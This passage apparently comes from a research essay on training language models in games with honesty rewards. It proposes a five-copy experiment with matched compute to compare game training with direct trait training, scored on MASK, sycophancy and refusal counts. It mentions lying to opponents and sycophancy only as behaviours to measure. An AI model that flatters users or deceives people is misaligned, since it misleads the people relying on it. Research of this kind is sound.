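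These advantages suggest training models in games but rewarding them for honesty. OpenAI has done something similar. One of the 12 areas in its study was "Games and multi-agent interactions", which included hidden information, negotiation and repeated play. OpenAI rewarded replies in this area for showing the traits rather than for winning. But the study doesn't report results for the area separately, so it's unknown how much the games contributed.

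### A fair comparison

None of these studies compares matching models trained on games with ones trained directly for honesty or helpfulness, and none tests whether adding competitive play to direct training helps. The closest comparison is between GAMESMITH's games and its non-game problems, but it concerns reasoning rather than honesty or helpfulness.

OpenAI's design would work well for a direct comparison. Researchers could start five copies of one model and give each the same ordinary training for 95 percent of the computation. The remaining 5 percent would differ:

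- more ordinary training
- a game with a reward for winning
- the same game with a reward for honest and helpful play
- trait conversations
- half trait conversations and half the game with the honesty reward

Every copy of the model should be trained with the same amount of computation, because a long game uses far more than a short conversation. The researchers should also report how much it cost to build the game, write the conversations and grade the replies. They would then test every copy on MASK, sycophancy, customer support with tools and everyday requests, and count refusals separately from honest answers.

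If the mixed copy did better than the one trained only on trait conversations, adding games would have helped. If the two did equally well, games could still be worthwhile if they cost less. The second and third copies would show whether the game or its reward made the difference. OpenAI's control with the helpfulness reward gives some reason to expect it would be the reward, but that control used conversations with a single assistant. A game with opponents who remember a lie might turn out differently.
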